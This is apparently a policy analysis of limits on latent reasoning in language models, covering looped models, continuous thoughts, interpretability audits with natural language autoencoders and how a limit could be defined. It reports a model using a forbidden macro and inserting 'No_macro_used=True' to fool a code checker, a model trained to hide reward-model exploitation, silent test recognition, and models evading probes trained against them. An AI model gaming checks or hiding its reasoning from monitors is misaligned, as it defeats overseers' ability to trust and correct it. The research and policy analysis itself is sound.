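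Their measure, success at predicting text, depends heavily on how many facts a model has stored. Zhu and colleagues found that looping doesn't help models store more facts, since looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Looped models were much better at combining facts, which may be why they do relatively well on reasoning tests.

In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found the same split at Meta. They used equal computing power to train a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion. With four loops, the looped model averaged 36.5% on two reasoning tests, against 36.4% for the ordinary one. But it averaged 46.7% across all 14 tests, against 50.2%, and scored 27.1% on trivia questions, against 39.8%. It also needed about one and a half times as much computation to run,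 and a fifth loop brought almost no improvement.

Saving memory matters most where memory is scarce, as on a phone. For one training budget, Chen and colleagues' fitted formula gives two loops as the best choice if the model has to fit into 3 gigabytes, and no looping if it can take up 10 gigabytes. The best number of loops in the formula also rises with the training budget, so this may not hold for much larger models. A limit that exempted small models would preserve much of this memory saving, the benefit that researchers have measured most consistently.

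### Better answers for the same budget

A developer with plenty of memory would care more about whether looping improves a model without extra computation. The largest controlled comparison is *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer stores many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so a model can store more parameters without doing more computation. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the model narrower to offset the added computation, and added experts to restore the lost parameters. This kept stored parameters, computation per token and the key-value cache almost equal to those of the ordinary models.

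The looped models needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The 95% intervals are 4% to 14% for the lowest estimate and 8% to 28% for the highest. The gains were largest on computer code. Three or four passes did worse than two, because each extra pass forced the model to be even narrower. The largest model stored 54 billion parameters but used only about 1.6 billion for each token. The researchers say that predicting results for computation budgets thousands of times larger would require training runs at that scale.

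In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the looping itself had produced the gain. The SMELT recipe makes a model deeper and narrower to make room for a second pass, and either change might help on its own. As a control, they built an ordinary model with the same depth and width as the looped one but separate parameters for every layer. They halved the number of experts in each middle layer to keep the total number of parameters about the same. Compared with a standard model, the looped model reduced the error by 6.3 thousandths of a bit per byte of text and the unlooped control by 7.0, a difference within the noise. Switching the standard model to a newer training algorithm, Muon, reduced the error by 23.6 thousandths.

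Both results could be right. The models in *LoopTitan* stored at most 3 billion parameters and trained on much less text than those in *SMELT*. At the larger size, looping may have begun to help slightly, though that benefit was also within the noise. The two papers also conflict on whether adding layers helps an ordinary model. In *SMELT*, an ordinary model got worse when the researchers increased it from 12 layers to 18, while in *LoopTitan* a very similar model improved. Until someone explains this difference, *SMELT* is good evidence that the whole recipe works and weaker evidence that looping is the reason.

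This dispute affects how a limit should be written. The unlooped control performs as many layers of computation between one token and the next as the looped model does. If Tian and colleagues are right, developers would lose almost nothing under a ban on reusing layers, but the ban would also achieve little, because they could get the same unreadable computation by stacking more layers. A cap on total depth would limit both methods and take away some of the gain.

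Other comparisons show larger benefits but control for less. *Parcae* (2026) reports gains of 1.2 to 2.0 points on a general set of tests when a developer uses extra training computation for loops instead of more text, with the number of parameters fixed. The resulting model needs more computation to run. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 18 trillion tokens. A second loop raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 43.0% to 64.4%, but a third cut it to 27.6%. The 21-point gain is the most impressive figure in this literature, but it comes from one model for each number of loops, and the scores vary so much that it is hard to know how much a second loop would help another developer.

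Two loops worked best in both *SMELT* and *LoopCoder-v2*. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a recipe that aims to gain more from further loops, and tests it on models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters. For now, a cap that allowed two passes would give up little that anyone has demonstrated beyond small models.

### What latent reasoning costs

Looped models mostly keep the parallel training that makes ordinary transformers efficient to train, although each loop adds computation. Coconut can't train the latent part of its reasoning in parallel. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explains that companies rarely train a model for longer than six months, and that a deeper model takes longer to process each batch of text, so it gets through fewer batches in that time. Larger batches help only up to a point.

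Users may also have to wait longer. In a standard looped model, each pass can start only after the previous one finishes, so with three passes through the whole stack, a token takes about three times as long and the key-value cache is three times the size. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this by running the loops for neighbouring tokens in parallel. However, each loop after the first then receives the previous token's state instead of the current token's, which they think is why a third loop made the model worse. A looped model that writes as much as before is still slower, but a model that replaced 90 written tokens with six continuous thoughts would answer sooner, because every written token needs its own forward pass.

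Designs that replace words altogether also have no existing examples of continuous thoughts to learn from, whereas models learn to reason in text from an enormous quantity of human writing. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without first showing it written solutions, it scored 14.4% on school mathematics, slightly below the 16.5% scored by a model trained to answer without reasoning. Looped models can train on ordinary text from the start, which partly explains why they have reached larger sizes.

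Reinforcement learning, which turns a language model into a reasoning model, has also been difficult to apply. Zhu and colleagues tried two versions on Ouro, and neither improved it significantly. The software that generates answers quickly during this training is designed for models that take the same number of steps for every token, but Ouro can stop looping early. Using a fixed number of loops did not help either, and the researchers suspect that their small models had little left to gain.

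### Whether developers would switch without a limit

If the drawbacks of latent reasoning outweigh its benefits for developers, they will avoid it anyway and a limit is unnecessary. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six reasons to expect developers to switch to latent reasoning and seven to doubt it, but many of them overlap.

Three of the six arguments for a switch are based on the idea that hidden states can do more than words. Text discards information, training may find better ways to reason inside a model's weights than in a vocabulary, and a model that can reason both ways can always fall back on text. Hidden states may well prove more capable in the long run, but these arguments leave out the drawbacks of switching. Four of the seven arguments against a switch cover them: human text is uniquely good training data, recurrent models are harder to train in parallel,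 deeper ones are slower, and decades of attempts have not produced one that works at scale. Both sides also draw an analogy with human thought, but it gives little support to either, since Einstein said that he thought without words and most people still find it useful to write things down.

The best argument for switching to recurrent models is that recurrence may be becoming less of a handicap in training. Developers once used about 100 times as much computing power on pretraining, where a model learns from text, as on everything afterwards. When the company xAI announced Grok 4, it implied that the two were about equal for that model. Recurrence is much less of a handicap in later training, because even an ordinary transformer has to generate its answers one token at a time during that stage. A company could therefore pretrain an ordinary model on human text and make it recurrent afterwards.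 Hao and colleagues did this with GPT-2, and researchers have since published many other ways of adding recurrence.

However, nobody has publicly made neuralese work at scale. Under the post's definition, a model reasons in neuralese only if it can perform more than 10,000 dependent operations without passing through readable text. At the post's estimate of about five operations per layer, the larger Ouro model, which runs its 48 layers four times, performs about 960. The looped models of 2026 are therefore not counterexamples.

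The last two arguments are that developers and customers want to read the reasoning so they can find faults and catch misuse. One commenter on the post adds that readable reasoning may make models more capable, because someone can find a faulty step and train the model on a corrected version. According to the post, companies probably wouldn't keep reasoning readable for long if neuralese models turned out to be much better.

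Modest looping looks likely with or without such worries, since it is compatible with current methods. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) already lists a looped coding model with 40 billion parameters alongside the ordinary version. Long chains of latent reasoning are harder to predict because they depend on whether a large model can be successfully converted after pretraining. A ban would make no difference if this conversion can't work, but if it can, a ban will be much easier to agree on before companies have products that depend on latent reasoning.

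### The monitorability tax

Whether companies would keep their models readable voluntarily depends on what it costs them. The monitorability tax is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. It can take the form of a bigger computing bill, as when OpenAI matched a larger model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, or of a weaker product. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on how this cost compares with the benefit to society. For two models that perform equally well:

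tax = (cost of the readable model − cost of the latent model) ÷ cost of the latent model

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models get the same score on every test that customers care about. The latent model costs $1.00 per task to run, and the readable one costs $1.30, a tax of 30%. Reading the reasoning is worth $0.10 per task to the developer, who can find faults sooner and catch misuse, and another $0.50 per task to everyone else, because it prevents accidents.

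| Tax | Extra cost per task | Net effect on the developer | Net effect on everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.55 |
| 30% | $0.30 | −$0.20 | +$0.30 |
| 80% | $0.80 | −$0.70 | −$0.20 |

At 5%, a sensible developer keeps its model readable anyway, and a voluntary pledge only records that decision. At 30%, readable reasoning is still worth having, but each developer does better by giving it up. A company that handles 100 million tasks a year would lose $20 million a year by keeping its promise. It would do much worse if a rival switched to the latent model and charged $1.10 per task, because the readable model would then lose money at any price customers would accept, even counting the $0.10. No company faces that rival if they all keep their models readable, so a voluntary agreement could hold at 30%, but only if the companies can check on each other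 and no serious competitor stays outside it. A higher tax increases what a company gains by cheating, which strengthens the case for a law. On these numbers, the limit costs more than it is worth at 80%.

The middle row covers taxes from 10% to 60%. The upper end depends on the $0.50, which nobody knows how to measure. Someone who thinks monitoring might prevent a catastrophe would set it far higher, and someone who doubts that models write down what matters would set it near zero.

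Some of the results above can be used to estimate how much extra computation developers would need if they gave up reasoning outside text. The savings in *SMELT* imply that an ordinary model needs about 7% to 22% more training computation than an equally good looped one, and about the same computation to run. If Tian and colleagues are right about where the gain comes from, giving up looping would require almost no extra computation. Both estimates concern models that still write out their reasoning, so giving up looping also brings less benefit than giving up designs that replace the chain of thought altogether. For those designs, nobody has published a comparison of two large, equally capable models, so the amount of extra computation is still a guess.

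## Reading internal states as a substitute for readable text

Requiring models to reason in text makes sense only while no other method does the same job with fewer drawbacks. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal states. If they succeed, a monitor could read those states directly, and a ban on latent reasoning would be unnecessary. This objection matters even to people who trust written reasoning. Every forward pass involves far more computation than one token can reveal, so developers will need tools for reading internal states whether or not the law permits latent reasoning.

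It is much less clear that the tools can replace text. The most impressive results come from frontier models that reason in text, while the experiments on latent reasoning use very small models. None of the studies below tests the tools on a frontier model that uses latent reasoning.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder compresses something and then rebuilds the original from the compressed version. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, the compressed version is a passage of English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works as follows:

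1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study and record its internal state h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original state.
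4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The researchers report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

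Nothing in the reward requires the description to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries, written by another Claude model, of what a language model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers also checked finished NLAs for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

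### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, at points where nothing in the message obviously suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

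In another audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written output did not mention a grader. The Decoder reports that the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

The tool also suggested that Claude often recognises a test without writing this down, as in the blackmail test described earlier. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

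Nobody can check these percentages against what the model recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Pushing the model's internal states towards the idea of being tested raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it. The rates are useful for comparing tests, but they can be too low. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer cases than simply reading the model's text did, apparently because the researchers applied it to only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long.

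In an auditing game, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour without seeing the training data. It succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. An NLA trained on a layer just below the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring program, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up did not.

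The descriptions contain many errors. According to The Decoder, claims about general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods. This approach suits an investigator who has time to follow up a lead much better than it suits an automatic monitor that has to decide whether to block an action.

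The computation required is another obstacle to routine monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to do so throughout a training run. Latent reasoning would have the same problem. Coconut uses six continuous thoughts on a school mathematics problem, and describing each in 500 tokens would take 3,000 tokens, about 100 times as many as the written solution. Checking only a few states takes less computation but can miss a lot, as the blackmail test shows.

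### Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

Training rewards a description if the reconstructor can rebuild the state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can meet this test by identifying the state without explaining what the state does, just as a witness can pick a man out of a crowd by his red hat without knowing his job.

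*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this objection by asking whether a monitor could use the descriptions to pick the one correct account out of nine. The descriptions could be matched to their own states perfectly, but the monitor did much worse when the wrong accounts were fluent and false in just one claim. The 95% interval for its score was 0.471 to 0.728, where guessing scores 0.5. Because the central estimate was above chance, the paper finds a weak signal of truth, but a monitor could not safely rely on it.

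Measurements in the same paper show why the reward does so little to discourage a false detail. Changing one token in an account turned the reconstructed vector by 1.6 degrees, but that vector was already 22 degrees away from the true state, so the effect of a wrong word is easily lost in the existing error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

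A more convincing check is to change the state and see whether the model behaves as the description implies. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, its NLA's descriptions pointed to the word "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt a state from each version and added the difference to the model's actual state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. They also used the same method to change a described reward for even numbers into a penalty, which made the model much more likely to give the odd number that the user had requested. At least some descriptions therefore capture information that the model uses. But each claim needs a separate experiment, which a live monitor would rarely have time to run.

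More training does not reliably solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard method produced more useful descriptions as training continued, but also more unsupported details, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues limited the growth in unsupported details, without losing the gains, by changing the reward so that descriptions had to distinguish between ranges of possible states. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks with changes that included reading several layers and positions at once, but found that long training could worsen performance on some of those tasks. The tools are improving, but a higher reconstruction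 score is not sufficient evidence of improvement.

### Reading continuous thoughts in small models

Latent reasoning models are a more direct test of whether tools can replace text, because they never write down their intermediate steps. The simplest tool is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. It converts an internal state into token probabilities the same way the model does when producing output, which shows which words or numbers the state most resembles.

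Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that this worked surprisingly well on a CODI model with one billion parameters in a short project, *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. Projection showed 8 in the third continuous thought and 16 in the fifth.

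To test whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced its continuous thoughts with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate values, and fell if they had different ones. When they replaced only the fifth thought, the model gave the answer implied by the substituted value much more often than after a random replacement, though it still did not change its answer very often. The model also did part of the calculation while processing the question, so the continuous thoughts did not contain everything it used. When the researchers erased the specific numbers from the question, the model could answer almost nothing, and restoring its original thoughts brought accuracy back to only about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

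In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama (one billion). They searched the ten most likely tokens at each step, along with numbers from the question, for a complete correct solution to a school mathematics problem. They found one in 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. The search found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, which indicates that it rarely matched solutions by chance.

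A monitor usually won't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that proposes possible steps, changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method recovered a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower when the answer was wrong. This is a serious weakness for safety, because monitoring matters most when the model does something it should not.

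On logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the continuous thoughts, so there was almost nothing in those thoughts to read. This fits the earlier evidence that Coconut's training schedule explains its success on those problems.

Other tools, such as probes and the decoder that SIM-CoT trains alongside the model, need to be trained. Ferreira and colleagues compared these tools in the hint-following study described earlier. The table gives results on problems outside the monitors' training data; a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

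| What the monitor reads | CODI, arithmetic | SIM-CoT, arithmetic | CODI, everyday knowledge | SIM-CoT, everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The decoder's text | – | 0.74 | – | 0.63 |
| Internal states, with a probe | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Turning the continuous thoughts into text hardly helped on unfamiliar arithmetic problems, and reading the decoder's text worked less well than reading the answer alone. On everyday questions, the decoder mostly produced variations on a sentence beginning with "People", whatever was asked. Only the probe was clearly better than reading the answer, and it failed on SIM-CoT's everyday questions. Recovering the steps of a sum is evidently much easier than recovering why a model chose an answer.

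### Whether larger models would stay readable

The evidence on whether model size affects how many solutions can be recovered is mixed. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of solutions they could recover from CODI changed by no more than eight percentage points, but the share they could recover from Coconut fell by as much as 49 points. Two model sizes cannot establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

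The problems were also short. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI on longer sequences of operations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that it found intermediate results in tasks with fewer than three steps. A plan to sabotage a project could require hundreds of steps and would involve ideas that do not correspond to a single number or word.

The training method may matter even more than size. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, so their continuous thoughts may be readable because they imitate text. *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, a blog post, offers some support for this. Its tool for translating CODI's continuous thoughts worked better when the tool was trained on ordinary text tokens than when it was trained on the thoughts themselves, which suggests that the two kinds of state remain similar. Cywinski and colleagues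 warn that a model trained purely with reinforcement learning, with no written reasoning to imitate, may develop much stranger representations. Developers who wanted latent reasoning to go beyond what text can do would have good reason to train a model this way.

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that latent reasoning could be easier to read in the long run. It predicts that heavily trained models will stop writing understandable chains of thought anyway. A continuous thought that contains a whole idea might then be easier to interpret than the same idea spread over several strange tokens. The post puts the chance that its main point is false at about 80%. The argument relies on each continuous thought containing a complete idea. A commenter on the post doubts this, and the CODI experiments found that some important calculation happened elsewhere.

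Developers might try to make the states readable on purpose. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the model so that its states are easier to decode, and measures the resulting loss in its ability to predict text. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some continuous thoughts for information that a monitor needs. This might disappoint, because they found that SIM-CoT was no easier to monitor than CODI, even though SIM-CoT trained every continuous thought to correspond to a written step.

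Training could also make a readable state less informative. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects bad behaviour, the model may keep the behaviour and change the states the probe reads. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attacks of this kind defeated probes, and they leave open whether continuous thoughts would remain informative under reinforcement learning. Monitoring internal states instead of text therefore does not remove the danger of training against the monitor.

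NLAs are also limited in models that reason for longer between tokens, because they describe what one state contains, not the computation that turns one state into the next. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* is an early proposal for a related tool that would describe the change across several layers, which might suit looped models better.

### What better tools would mean for a limit

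One could conclude from this research that limits should be lifted as the tools improve. If the reason for a ban is that nobody can read latent reasoning, the ban is no longer needed once people can read it well enough. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show that latent reasoning can sometimes be read, which is a good reason not to make a ban permanent. But their successes mostly concern correct answers to school mathematics problems, so they are a weak argument for dropping a ban now. A rule could instead accept any tool as a substitute for readable text if it performs well enough on the model in question.

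The other conclusion is that limits give researchers time to improve the tools. Cywinski and colleagues come close to this position. They strongly support keeping chains of thought readable, and they also want researchers to prepare tools in case latent reasoning becomes standard. Readable models help researchers prepare because they can compare a tool's output with the text. Anthropic checked its NLAs' output against the original passage and found invented details. A long chain of continuous thoughts would leave far less text to check against, so it would be safer to find a tool's weaknesses before depending on it.

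However, time alone would not produce better tools. A company that can keep reading text has less commercial reason to pay for interpretability research, and a ban might reduce that incentive further. The argument is much stronger for a limit that comes with funding for that research and a date for reviewing the evidence.

Researchers also need latent reasoning models to study. They needed published versions of CODI and Coconut to learn that projection can recover intermediate sums and that a trained decoder can produce empty phrases. Most of this work requires only a model with about a billion parameters, so a limit on large models would not affect it. But researchers cannot tell from small models whether the tools still work at the frontier. To find out, someone would have to train a large latent reasoning model. That need is the best argument for exempting safety research, but the exemption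 would be risky because it would allow the training that the limit is meant to prevent.

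## Defining the designs and training methods a limit covers

A developer has to be able to tell whether a limit on latent reasoning covers a model it is still planning, and an inspector should reach the same answer about the finished model. Similar wordings can lead to opposite answers. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, found that some architectural changes could make chains of thought significantly harder to monitor. A drafter has to identify those changes without banning many harmless ones.

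### Four wordings tried on the same cases

A drafter could start from any of four prohibitions:

- no recurrence
- no design whose unwritten computation can grow without bound
- no internal states passed between steps or between agents
- no training that makes written reasoning less readable

Two of these would ban today's ordinary models if a court read them literally. *What is neuralese?*, a September 2026 post that calls for regulation, uses "recurrence" for any loop that feeds a model's output back in, including when the model reads text it has just written. Every transformer also passes internal states from token to token in its key-value cache, and Redwood Research considers it "wholly unreasonable" to count a model as opaque just because it uses a cache. In the table, "recurrence" therefore means feeding internal states back through layers they have already passed, and a single model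 may keep an ordinary cache.

Two of the test cases are state-space models and diffusion language models. A state-space model, such as Mamba, carries a running numerical summary of the text from each token to the next. A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it over several rounds. Some, such as LLaDA and Dream, keep only text between rounds, while others, such as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, also keep internal numbers.

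The last column shows how much each design adds to opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research defines as the longest chain of dependent computation between readable steps.

| Case | No recurrence | No unbounded computation | No passing of internal states | No training that harms readability | Added depth (Redwood Research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with twice the layers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | About double |
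| Looped model with a small, fixed number of loops | Banned | Allowed | Unclear whether a loop is a "step" | Allowed | Up to the number of loops times as deep |
| Coconut-style continuous thoughts | Banned | Banned, unless the developer fixes their number | Banned | Unclear, because training removes text instead of garbling it | Very large |
| State-space model | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Moderate |
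| Diffusion model, only text between rounds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Little or none |
| Diffusion model that also keeps internal numbers | Banned | Banned, unless the developer fixes the number of rounds | Banned | Unclear | Large |
| Agents sharing stored internal states | Allowed, if no agent is recurrent | Banned, if the chain of agents can grow | Banned | Allowed | Sometimes small |
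| Ordinary transformer whose text has drifted into jargon | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, if training caused the drift | None |
| Image generator | Banned, if it keeps internal states between rounds | Allowed, with a fixed number of rounds | Banned, if it keeps internal states between rounds | Allowed | Out of scope |

### Recurrence and depth

A ban on recurrence treats two nearly identical models differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through eight layers in all, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, which nobody proposes to ban. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a model that loops 100 layers ten times and a model with 1,000 separate layers are both dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used this reasoning to defend Astra, saying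 that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The ban also covers state-space models, for little reason. Redwood Research points out that a mathematically equivalent method computes Mamba's running summary in parallel, with only slightly more depth than a transformer, even though the summary looks like a private memory that can develop indefinitely. But it calls the extra depth of Kimi-K3, a model with a related design, "somewhat concerning".

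Still, a flat ban has one advantage: it sets no number that developers can try to raise. *What is neuralese?* reports a worry among safety researchers that developers will take small steps, each complying with earlier commitments, until the important safeguards are gone. It also questions whether a low number of loops is a real limit on a model or a setting that someone can change. In the recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues trained, users can choose the number of loops. A rule that permits some looping should therefore apply to the highest number of loops a company runs, whatever the default.

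### What "unbounded" means

A ban on unbounded computation handles small loops better, but "unbounded" needs a careful definition, because even an ordinary transformer's depth has no upper bound as its text gets longer. At each layer, attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, or about 10 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. With continuous thoughts, by contrast, going from 1,000 steps to a million makes the chain of computation 1,000 times as long.

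The definition can therefore specify how fast depth may grow. It could allow depth to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, as in transformers and Mamba, but forbid growth in proportion to the number of steps, as in Coconut. This rule is precise enough for an engineer to apply to a design on paper.

Limiting the growth rate alone is not enough. Every real model has a maximum context length, so a developer could argue that its latent reasoning is bounded. Hao and colleagues fixed the number of continuous thoughts in advance in most of their Coconut experiments, so a lawyer could argue that those models comply. A looped model that always runs 10,000 loops also complies, because its depth hardly grows. To cover such models, the rule also needs a cap on depth, which someone has to choose.

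### Messages, memories and changing weights

The strongest case for banning the passing of internal states is agents that exchange them. A limit on unusual architectures can miss the problem, because each agent can be an ordinary transformer, as in the experiments by Zou and colleagues. A cap on depth can miss it too. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) concedes that agents sharing parts of their caches could communicate in worrying ways while adding very little depth. A rule based on depth therefore needs a separate clause on communication.

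That clause could easily cover too much, because agents may also share the cache of a document that an overseer can read. An exemption could cover any internal state that a model can compute from readable text in a single forward pass. It would allow agents to share the document's cache but not a cache of continuous thoughts.

A model that stores internal states and retrieves them a week later also has a loop, though a slow one. Redwood Research counts such memories towards depth but finds them somewhat less worrying than Coconut. It also describes an alternative definition that would permit loops as slow as one step per day or week.

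A limit that mentions only "internal states" may not cover information that a model stores in its weights. In test-time training, a model adjusts its own weights while it works on a task, so it can carry unreadable information from one step to the next. Redwood Research counts these updates towards depth, but accepts that others could reasonably treat many of them differently. It worries most about versions in which developers train the model to make updates that will help it later in the task, because this rewards the model for storing useful information in its weights. A limit has to exempt ordinary training between tasks, because otherwise every model would breach it.

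### What counts as readable text

A rule that measures computation between readable steps depends on what "readable" means. Redwood Research proposes conditions that a developer can check before training starts:

1. The model first learned to produce this kind of output by imitating material that people understand, which can include computer code and images as well as prose.
2. The model still uses the same vocabulary, with virtually no new symbols.
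3. The developer has not changed the model so that its tokens stand for some other kind of data.
4. Training does not run backpropagation through the tokens. (Backpropagation traces an error back through a network to work out how to adjust each weight. In normal training it stops at every written token.)

The condition on vocabulary excludes both Coconut and "abstract chain of thought", in which a model reasons in newly invented symbols. Without the condition on other kinds of data, a company could get around the limit by taking a latent reasoning model and using a natural language autoencoder to pass each internal state to the next step as a long passage of English. All the reasoning would technically pass through text, but training would have shaped that text to carry the internal states, and its apparent meaning could have little to do with what the model was working out.

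Text that has drifted into jargon still counts as readable under these conditions. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning models used words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far too often, in senses that were hard to pin down. Counting such text as readable will seem odd to someone who wants a limit so that people can follow a model's reasoning. Redwood Research accepts this result because it wants a definition that can guide decisions about which models to train, and a company can't know before training whether the text will drift.

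It also considers other tests for a readable step, such as limiting how many bits a model can pass on at a time. This limit needs no judgement about meaning, but it would allow abstract chain of thought and need detailed rules to stop developers from moving information through caches instead. Relying only on the ban on backpropagation would be simpler still, but nobody knows whether that would make designs like Coconut much less attractive.

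Requiring the text to stay legible would deal with jargon directly. A developer in danger of failing, though, would be tempted to train the text to look like clean English, which could make it a worse guide to the model's reasoning. A stricter test would have another program reword the reasoning as the model produces it, and require the model to perform equally well. Passing would be good evidence that the model was not hiding information in odd phrasing. But rewording can already moderately reduce performance in models without special training for it, and no developer could be sure in advance of passing.

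A limit also has to specify which models it covers, because some models, such as image generators, may revise their internal states many times without being able to plan anything. Redwood Research proposes to cover general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a variety of tasks such as mathematics, coding and writing, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It would exclude image generators, including one attached to a general-purpose model, provided that the attachment doesn't improve the model at anything else. Redwood Research wrote this for a disclosure scheme, but a limit could use the same scope. When a model draws pictures as part of its reasoning, Redwood Research would accept them as readable if they still mean what they show, but not if training had led the model to use them to store arbitrary data.

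### Whether the concept is too vague for a binding rule

In a 2026 online debate about how to write a ban, one participant doubted that anyone could define the target well enough. The participant thought "neuralese", training on the chain of thought and loss of monitorability were all too vague for a binding rule to be enforced consistently and also solve the problem, and preferred a rule based on how models perform in monitoring tests.

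Another participant split the concept into two parts. The first is text that becomes uninterpretable through scale, training pressure or drift. The participant thought developers would definitely have to deal with this, but that it was unclear how serious it would be. The second is an architecture with unbounded serial depth, trained to use that depth. The participant put the chance of this becoming a problem at about 25%, but thought it could quickly become much more dangerous. Banning such an architecture would be feasible because it has a precise mathematical definition.

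The second participant is right that the growth of depth can be defined exactly, but where to set the cap and what counts as readable text remain matters of judgement. Redwood Research admits that its conditions for readable text would rely a good deal on human judgement when a new architecture appears. These difficulties matter most for designs near the boundary, such as models with a few loops. A model that reasons through thousands of continuous thoughts is much easier to classify.

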